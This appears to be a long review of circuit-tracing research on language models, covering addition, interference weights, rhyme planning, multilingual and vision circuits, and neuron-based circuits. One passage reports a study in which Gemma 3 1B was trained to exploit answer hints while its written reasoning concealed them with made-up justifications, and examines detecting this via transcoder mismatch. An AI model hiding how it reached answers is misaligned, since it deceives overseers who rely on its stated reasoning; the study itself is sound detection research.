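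The combination features, such as the one for 6 plus 9, are a necessary middle step because a feature adds up its inputs and is active only if the total exceeds a threshold. This means a single feature can't detect only the sums equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. If it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the contributions from those four numbers add up to more than twice the threshold. The same four contributions make up the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of those totals must also exceed the threshold, and the feature will also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. A feature for 6 plus 9 avoids this problem because swapping the second numbers of 36+59 and 46+69 gives 36+69 and 46+59, where the last digits are still 6 and 9.

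To see how the features connect in general, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the fixed weights between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8. The graphs for 36+59 and 47+28 should therefore contain different features for the digits being added, but share some features for a sum ending in 5.

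So the general arrangement holds across sums, while some individual features change. Almost no features represent the full answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model, as seen through the transcoder, combines several rough rules instead of following one coherent procedure.

### A helix or a lookup table

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition by starting with how models represent numbers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found directions in a model's activity that track a number's size, and others that track its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. As numbers increase, the representation moves along a line for size and around a circle for a remainder, which together trace a helix.

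A model can add on such a circle by rotating. On the circle for last digits, each number is a tenth of a turn past the one before, so 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Adding these gives 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round the circle, at 5. The same method works for any two numbers, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits.

Transcoder features look more like the lookup table. Each one is active on few inputs, so a set of them has to divide a circle into separate pieces. Ameisen and colleagues interpret their features as high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method, and they suspect that some of the less important ones are artefacts of the periodic representation. But the helix doesn't account for some important features that represent numbers starting with 9 or 95, because those numbers don't recur at regular intervals.

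If the model uses one rotation for all sums, the graphs of 36+59 and 47+28 make that single mechanism look like two different table entries. Comparing only the features would then understate how much the two runs have in common.

### Twelve prompts that lead to "during"

Outside arithmetic, researchers can't list every input, but they can check whether a feature is active on other prompts that fit its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A feature that meant "say 'during'" would be active on all twelve, but every feature they found was active on only some of them. Larger transcoders had less general features.

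One cause is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features instead of one broad one. Each might represent a different kind of context that calls for "during". A related problem is feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate on some cases that narrower features cover. For example, a feature for US cities might be inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

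Narrow features make it hard to tell whether a model uses the same circuit on two prompts. Suppose one graph contains three features that promote "during", and another contains four other features that promote the same word. The model may have used the same mechanism on both prompts or two different ones. Researchers can group the features into supernodes, but then the answer depends on how they chose the groups.

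A smaller transcoder has broader features but captures less of the computation. Several groups have proposed sparse autoencoders that learn both broad and narrow features, which may help with this tradeoff. Ameisen and colleagues expect that transcoders will need something similar, because the right level of detail depends on the question.

### Weights that apply to every prompt

The other approach is to leave out individual prompts and read the fixed connections between features. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer of a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is

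V(s → t) = [sum over layers m of d_s(m)] · e_t

where d_s(m) and e_t are the decoder and encoder vectors from the edge formula, and the sum again runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. Multiplied by the source's activation, this weight gives the part of an edge that passes straight through the residual stream, ignoring normalisation. It leaves out whatever attention heads carry between tokens.

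Virtual weights can't be read directly as a map of the whole stand-in, because many of them are interference, which doesn't help the model. Interference arises because a model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and almost every pair has some weight between them. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

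In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the effect in a tiny network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starting values. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights from one run were unrelated to those from the other. In a more complicated network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

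A more reliable test is to remove the weight between two features and see whether the model's predictions get worse, but 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference was the main reason Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which describe a single prompt and include only features active on it.

A cheaper correction uses co-activation, meaning how often and how strongly two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight by a factor that they estimate from a large sample of text:

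corrected weight = V(s → t) × average of (z_s × z_t) ÷ average of z_t

Here z_s and z_t are the activations of the source and the target. Suppose the target has an activation of 2 on four tokens in the sample, and the source has an activation of 3 on two of those tokens. The products add up to 12 and the target's activations to 8, so the factor is 1.5 and a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 0.75. A source with a virtual weight of 5 gets a corrected weight of zero if it is never active on the same token as the target.

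After this correction, far more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. They included connections to another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee, while many unrelated features dropped out. But some connections with tiny virtual weights rose to the top because the features were often active together. The corrected list partly reflects which topics occur together in text, whether or not one feature influences the other. Like other filters based on co-activation, the correction handles suppression badly.

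### Interference in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were the first to measure the harm from individual interference weights in a trained language model. They studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, and wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights.

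The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths usually lower that score enough to cancel the effect, but whenever the weight does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the prediction loss rises when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

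Large virtual weights are sometimes useful and sometimes misleading. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters, as expected from its label. A feature for line breaks in code got its largest positive weights from positions in the text, as if it depended on where the token was. But position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant input.

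Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, the usual unit of prediction loss. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats but still left about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, though most of the total benefit came from a small fraction of them.

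Better filtering alone is therefore unlikely to produce a readable map, even for a model this small. Turner and colleagues think researchers need different units, chosen so that most of the weights between them are useless and can be discarded. Addition was unusually easy because restricting the analysis to a narrow set of prompts had already removed most of the unrelated features.

### Changing the city

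Without a readable global map, researchers can still trace many prompts and look for what the traces have in common. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does this for Gemma 2 2B, grouping features by how they respond to related prompts. A language model writes these prompts, keeping the structure of the original prompt but changing its content.

When the city in the Dallas prompt changed to Oakland, 25 of the 39 selected features behaved the same way. Their average layer was 6.3, out of 26 layers. The other 14 had an average layer of 16.4, and most of them promoted specific words such as "Austin" or "Texas". The two-step explanation predicts this, because the model should recognise a question about a state capital in both cases, but the features for the state and the answer should change.

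Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair, with more overlap than about 93% of pairs of US states. A later version of the study covers 97 subjects in four areas. The table shows the overlap between two subjects' feature sets, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. The last column gives the share of shared features that went into the same group for both subjects.

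| Area | Pairs | Overlap, all layers | Early layers | Late layers | Same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 1,225 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 77% |
| Products | 91 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 65% |
| Books | 210 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 48% |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 71% |

All four areas had more overlap than chance would produce, but even for state capitals, a typical pair shared fewer than half of its features. Some of the overlap comes from the wording, because prompts that share words such as "capital" and "state" activate the same early features whatever the model does with them later.

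An intervention gives stronger evidence that part of the Dallas circuit works on other prompts. The study took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each prompt's own state and answer, and strengthened features from the Dallas graph. With the 22 features in the public, hand-annotated Dallas graph, this intervention could make the model answer "Austin" for 38 of the 49 states. Automatically grouped features worked for 40. The 100 most influential Dallas features, chosen without regard to meaning, worked for only six.

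The criterion for these success rates was lenient, because a state counted as a success if any of several combinations of features and strengths produced the answer. With the hand-picked features, only about a quarter of the individual attempts produced it. The comparison still shows that features with a recognisable role on one prompt can have the same effect on many others, and that high influence in a graph is a poor predictor of which features will do so.

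### Changing the wording

Rewording a prompt should be an easier test than changing its subject, but few researchers have measured how much a graph changes when only the wording does. The overlap figures above don't show this, although the probe-prompting study presents them as a comparison of different phrasings. The 1,225 pairs for state capitals are exactly the number of ways to pair 50 states, and the other totals also match pairs of subjects.

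*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this more directly on circuits that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B use to rate text, for example when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as computing it from a different half of the same data. On the sentence-inference task, the original and reworded circuits in Qwen shared 74.9% of their combined edges, compared with 65–70% for two halves of the data and less than 5% for random edges.

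Renaming the labels that mark each part of the prompt had a larger effect, lowering the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, the new circuit overlapped with the original about as little as circuits for different rating tasks overlap with each other. Formatting details that a person would ignore can therefore change which connections seem important. These circuits summarise many prompts, which evens out some of the variation, so graphs of single prompts might change more.

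*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares prompts that share only a concept, such as toxicity or sentiment. Its graphs trace back from a linear probe, a direction in the model's activity that distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs shared a core but differed in their less important parts. The features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They recurred most reliably for toxicity and sentiment, where a small set of features responds to particular words, and less reliably for reasoning.

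A random feature is a weak baseline, since most features are inactive on any given text. Some of the difference also follows from how the study chose its features, because a feature has to recur to be a good predictor across prompts. The result supports a shared set of features for each concept, but not a fixed circuit connecting them.

### Comparing the shape of graphs

Another way around the problem of narrow features is to compare how features connect, regardless of what they represent. Circuit-Motifs, a project by Michael J. Kenney that Neuronpedia lists among its community work, searches attribution graphs for motifs, small patterns of connections that occur more often than expected by chance. Kenney counted the three-node patterns in 99 graphs and compared the counts with those in 1,000 random rewirings of each graph. The rewirings preserved the number of edges into and out of each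 node and kept edges running from earlier to later layers.

Feedforward loops, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third, were more common than expected in every graph, whatever the task. In the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through Texas. On average, the number of loops was 25.7 standard deviations above that in the rewired graphs.

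A pattern that appears in every graph can't distinguish one algorithm from another. Some of the feedforward loops may also come from the transcoder. When it splits a concept into several similar features, those features often promote each other and the same later features, which creates many loops for a single step of the computation.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the shape of a graph can show that a model has made a mistake. The team, mostly at Meta, trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model work step by step through logical expressions, arithmetic expressions, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

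For each step, they computed a graph and summarized it with statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations, their spread across layers, and the density of their connections. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct. The table shows how often the classifier ranked a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

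| Training problems | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

When a classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of problem, it predicted errors from the graphs better than any of the methods that used only the model's output scores or its raw internal activity. But the signs of an error mostly did not carry over to other kinds of problems. A classifier trained on word problems did little better than guessing on arithmetic and worse than guessing on logic. Training on all three kinds restored most of the accuracy, so one classifier can learn the signs for all three, but it needs examples of each.

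The statistics on the shape of the connections were also the least useful. Removing them lowered accuracy on arithmetic from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those on feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%. Even the best classifier would work poorly as an error detector in practice, because to catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps it would also have to flag 37% of the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues also say that the method takes too much computation for routine use.

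Zhao and colleagues traced one mistake to a single feature. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly worked out 5+9=14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained a strongly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They present these corrections as a proof of concept. Switching off the same multiplication feature could cause a mistake on a step where multiplication is the right operation.

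## Do circuits found in one model appear in others?

The best-known results of circuit tracing come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. Researchers have since looked for several of them in open-weight models. Gemma 2 2B also answers the Dallas question in two steps, and models far smaller than Haiku also share features between languages. Planning a rhyme in advance seems to be rarer. Most open models retrieve the rhyme from the first line when generating the rhyming word, and only Gemma 3 27B is known to move it to the token position where Haiku's plan appears.

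### Two-step recall

Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both produce "Austin" through an intermediate step representing Texas, using groups of features with similar roles. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, cites this similarity as a sign that circuits can carry over between model families and sizes. But questions about US capitals are easy and common in training text, so the match is only weak evidence that circuits for more complicated behaviour also carry over.

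Some of the Haiku results most relevant to safety have had little follow-up. Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that nobody had used circuits for a systematic study of refusals, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or unfaithful chains of thought. A chain of thought is unfaithful if the model reached its answer in a different way from the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. One obstacle is that small models may not show the behaviour at all. Hanna and Ameisen left unfaithful reasoning out of their study because Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such complex tasks.

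### What counts as a plan?

Earlier studies often inferred planning from the fact that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could predict a later word. Hanna and Ameisen consider this too weak. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but such a model needs no plan. They require an internal representation of a specific word or concept that meets two conditions:

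- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later output it because of that representation. This is forward planning but not backward planning, because the model can produce the next word, "is", without representing the capital.

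They tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts where the next word has to agree with a later one:

| Prompt | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo |

Only the 14B model reliably chose "an", doing so on more than 80% of the prompts that called for it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", the more common article, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. On the dog questions, models below 14B could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so failure to work out the later word doesn't explain all the errors.

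In the 14B model's graph for the first prompt, features for accountants activate features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. On prompts where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models favour "a" anyway.

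The accountant features raise the score of "an" mostly through other features, not directly. When the researchers changed these planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much smaller than when the others could change too. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models also plan.

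The 4B and 8B models have planning features too, but far fewer are active when these models get "an" wrong than when they get it right. Planning therefore seems to develop gradually with model size. Results were weaker for the Spanish prompts, where the planning features respond to the English word for the answer, which has no grammatical gender.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words before the rhyme changed to suit "habit" instead. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. These results meet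 both conditions for planning. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words.

Hanna and Ameisen found a different process in Qwen3. The 14B model completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80% when matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its graphs show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. For "stayed", the model has separate features for the vowel and the final consonant.

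Researchers tested for forward planning by weakening the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and adding those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so these features influence a word several tokens later.

The change also altered the words in between, but this alone doesn't show that the model was preparing for the new rhyme. If it was, the altered line should lead to the new rhyme more easily than the original line does. The researchers removed the last word from both lines and had the model finish them while they kept adding the new rhyme features. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, which suggests little or no backward planning. But their automatic search found only some of the rhyme features, so the test may have missed weaker planning.

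Some graphs of the 14B model contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while the models continued simple stories, larger models more often adapted the surrounding phrase to fit the word. The effect depended heavily on how much the researchers strengthened the features, and only a small minority of couplets had them.

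Haiku might plan more simply because it is more capable. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested rhyming in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used no transcoders. Instead, they ran a model on two first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the model's internal state at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this worked for some of the larger models when they replaced the state at every layer:

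| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which the line break clearly mattered. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the effect at the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. The model had evidently copied the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of it. Replacing MLP outputs at the line break had no effect, so a standard attribution graph, which freezes attention patterns, would not show why the copying happened.

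Probes could also predict the upcoming rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, even though replacing that state changed almost nothing. This supports Hanna and Ameisen's objection to inferring a plan from a probe. A transcoder feature at the line break would need an intervention test for the same reason.

The Gemma 3 27B result is the closest known match to Haiku's planning, but only a partial one. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts to show where the model stores the rhyme, but they did not show that it chooses a specific word in advance or builds the line towards it. Transcoders for Gemma 3 27B are available, so researchers could look for features like Haiku's "rabbit" at the line break and test whether those features change the words before the rhyme.

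### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites worked in all three languages, and separate features determined the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

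The researchers could change each part separately. They replaced "opposite" with "synonym" using features from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This swap needed features at about four times their normal strength. The researchers could also replace "small" with "hot", or switch the output language.

Gemma 2 2B shows a similar division in the Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, where suppressing the Spanish features changed the language but not the sport. In the graph that Hanna and colleagues annotated, the 13 features in the Spanish group are all in layers 17 to 25, the last third of the model.

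Harrasse and colleagues examined whether such sharing depends on English dominating the training text. They trained four models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They also trained four smaller models with 4 layers on translated children's stories in the same mixtures, and one 12-layer model with no English. For each model, they trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on equal amounts of text in each language, so that the features would not favour the dominant language.

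They gave each feature a multilingual score based on how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages:

score = −(sum over languages of p × log p) ÷ log 5

Here p is the fraction of the feature's activating texts that are in a given language. The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.43 for a feature split equally between two, and 1 for a feature spread evenly over all five.

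In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. This held for every mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, which the team did not train, showed the same pattern. The 4-layer models did not show it, perhaps because they have too few layers.

The attribution graphs are better evidence of shared meaning than a high score, since a feature for numbers could also be active in every language and score high. For the sentence "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four", the English, French and German graphs have shared groups in the middle layers and language-specific groups near the output.

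A few features in the last layers have a large effect on which language the model outputs. Each is active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language. When Harrasse and colleagues set these features to zero and added those of another language, the right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually took further changes to make it the top prediction. In Haiku, the swap that changed the language involved features in the first few layers instead. The smaller models had similar early features only on some prompts, such as those with an open quotation mark.

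Shared features don't guarantee equal performance across languages. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer a question requiring several facts when asked in English but fail when asked the same question in another language. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to tokenisation. Although they trained their tokeniser on equal amounts of each language, it often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model reassembled in its first few layers.

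### Circuits that start from an image

Gemma 3 4B accepts images as well as text. It converts each image into 256 tokens, which pass through the same layers as the text tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* trained new per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for all 34 layers on a mixture of text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. These transcoders had lower reconstruction error at every layer than a set trained only on text, but the researchers tested each set on the kind of data it was trained on, so the errors aren't strictly comparable.

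They also had to adapt circuit-tracer, because image tokens in Gemma 3 can attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones. Labelling the features was harder than for text because image tokens have no readable content. The researchers instead used maps of the image regions that the model's vision component attended to, but these were often unclear. Thirty extra pictures of sea otters made the features in one sea otter graph much easier to interpret. Computing a graph took 20 minutes, but collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours on an H100.

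Some of the circuits resemble those in text models. The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". As in the California swap, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, taken from a second graph. The later features and the answer then changed to Earth. For a picture of the sum 1+2, visual features for the numeral 3 appeared in the middle layers, along with features for ranges of digits like those in Haiku's addition circuit. The researchers couldn't always tell which features performed the calculation and which only represented its result.

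Another graph suggests why the model reports five fingers when shown a picture of a six-fingered hand. Features for hands strongly activated features for "five", while visual features for the digit 6 were no more active than those for unrelated numbers. The researchers think the vision component also contributes by emphasising the general idea of a hand over its details.

Features that combine visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20, so images and words seem to stay separate for more than half of the model. By contrast, different languages already share features in the middle layers of the models that Harrasse and colleagues studied.

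The interventions are weaker evidence than those on Haiku because the researchers ran them on a version of Gemma in which transcoders replace the MLPs. The results confirm how this replacement model works, but the original could respond differently. The graphs also contained many near-duplicate visual features, and the researchers suspect a CLT might reduce the duplication.

### After a model has changed

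Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most research on model internals examines a single snapshot at the end of pre-training, while developers keep training or fine-tuning most models in use. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so transcoders trained on the original model may no longer approximate the fine-tuned one well.

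In a 2026 workshop paper, *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tried to use this misfit to detect hidden behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one. Its written reasoning never mentioned the hint and gave a made-up justification instead.

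The researchers then ran the fine-tuned model with Google DeepMind's CLTs for the original model. Reconstruction got worse mainly in layers 20 to 23, and they interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning added new computation there. They also found two features, in layers 12 and 15, that were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model and never in the original. They think these features may be part of a circuit for hiding the hint.

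But fine-tuning had also changed the format of the model's answers, and the CLTs could not separate this harmless change from the use of hints. Only about a tenth of the mismatch was specific to hints, so the two new features could reflect the new format instead.

The same problem affects another of Singhal and Kumar's results. The pattern of mismatch was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971), which they take as proof that the model has a general mechanism for concealment. But if most of the mismatch comes from a change in format, the two patterns would be similar with or without such a mechanism.

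A mismatch can have two sources, even at a single layer. Suppose x′ is the input that an MLP receives in the fine-tuned model, and MLP′ is the fine-tuned version of that MLP. The transcoder's error is then

MLP′(x′) − output(x′) = [MLP′(x′) − MLP(x′)] + [MLP(x′) − output(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the MLP's changed weights. The second is the error the transcoder would make on the same input if the MLP had not changed. This error can grow because earlier layers now produce inputs unlike those the transcoder was trained on. For example, if the new MLP outputs 5.0, the old MLP outputs 4.8, and the transcoder predicts 4.0 on the same input, then the total error is 1.0, and only 0.2 of it comes from changes in this MLP. A researcher who has both models can calculate the two parts separately.

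Neither part shows the purpose of a change. To isolate the effect of the hints, one could fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same questions and answer format but without hints, then compare the two. A good fit would not prove that the model is unchanged either, because the old transcoder could still reconstruct the MLP outputs well. Fine-tuning might change which tokens the attention heads attend to, or make the model use existing features in new situations.

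Another option is to update the transcoder along with the model. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German, then continued training its CLT on each new version. The features' vectors changed most in the last layers and hardly at all in the first, which fits their finding that late features control the output language. Some of the change could come from the extra CLT training. Training the CLT for equally long on the unchanged model would show how much.

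### What makes models hard to compare

Features have no common names across models, so researchers have to match them by their descriptions or their effects. A description such as "Texas" is so broad that two models can seem to match even when they use the concept quite differently. Requiring individual features to match would be too strict, because even two transcoders for the same layer of the same model can have few features in common. Before attributing a difference to the models, a researcher would need to show that it is larger than the difference between two transcoders for the same model.

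The quality of the transcoders also varies. The CLT for Haiku has about 70 times as many features as Google DeepMind's PLTs for Gemma 2 2B. If a feature is missing from a Gemma graph, the model may lack the concept or the transcoder may have failed to learn it. The type of transcoder can also change the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed in a toy model that CLTs can turn a chain of several steps into direct connections, so a CLT graph and a PLT graph could look quite different even if the two models use the same steps.

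Differences in ability also complicate comparisons between models. A graph of Qwen3 1.7B on the accountant prompt explains why it wrote "a", so it can't show how the model would plan for "an". Hanna and Ameisen could distinguish some planning failures from a lack of knowledge because they also tested whether the models knew the later word, a check that few comparisons include.

The open models in these studies are also small. Hanna and Ameisen describe their work on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters as the largest study of feature circuits in open models to date, and they attribute the scarcity of work on larger models to a lack of transcoders. Even Haiku, the usual point of comparison, was a lightweight model when it was released in October 2024.

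Some trends with size suggest that studying only small models would lead us to underestimate what larger ones do. Planning was stronger in larger Qwen3 models, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. But size alone doesn't determine which circuits a model has. Gemma 3 27B moved information about the rhyme to the line break, while Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, showed no sign of doing so.

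## Would neurons or other methods serve better?

Building a graph from the model's neurons doesn't require training a transcoder, and it avoids the transcoder's errors and possible shortcuts. Most researchers rejected neurons because superposition seemed to make them unreadable, and Anthropic's 2025 comparison clearly favoured transcoders. Later studies have found neurons far more usable than expected, though neuron circuits still take a lot of work to read. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since shifted towards research with more immediate uses in safety.

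### Anthropic's test of neurons

Nearly every neuron is at least slightly active on every token, so Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer neurons but discards more of the MLP's output. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both clearly outperformed these thresholded neurons.

A threshold on activation does not account for how much each neuron affects the answer. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 8 and adds 0.01 per unit to the logit of "Austin", while another has an activation of 0.5 and adds 0.6 per unit. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.30, but a threshold of 1 keeps only the first. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that Anthropic did not report the more direct comparison, which would replace transcoder features with neurons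 and keep the same tracing algorithm.

### Choosing neurons by their influence

Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce changed two things about earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). First, they used the activations of an MLP's neurons, whereas earlier studies had used the entries of the MLP's output. The MLP computes that output by multiplying each neuron's activation by a fixed vector and adding up the results. Its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training to align concepts with neurons, and nothing similar applies to the entries of the output. Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

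The second change was a better way to estimate each neuron's influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points and tends to be noisy in deep models. The researchers instead used RelP, which needs one backward pass rather than ten. Like Anthropic's algorithm, RelP freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, so it doesn't explain attention either.

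RelP must also handle the nonlinearity inside each neuron. In Llama 3 and many other recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it reads from the residual stream. One of them, the gate, first goes through a function that scales it by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP freezes this factor, which leaves a product of the two numbers, each scaled by a constant at most. Multiplying each number by its ordinary gradient counts this product twice. For example, if the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but each number gets 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients, so each number gets 3 and the total is correct.

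Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They selected the most influential neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, then tested them on 40 new pairs. In one test, they set all other neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. In the other, they set only the selected neurons to their averages and checked whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which made these circuits about as small as those built from SAE features.

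This result does not directly overturn Anthropic's, because it compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders. Agreement is also a simple grammatical task with a choice between two words. A short list of neurons can still have many connections. When the researchers started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed edges instead, they needed roughly 100,000 edges to keep just over 80% of the model's preference.

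### The Dallas question with neurons

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about the capital of the state containing Dallas. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another model had written.

The 23 neurons fell into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

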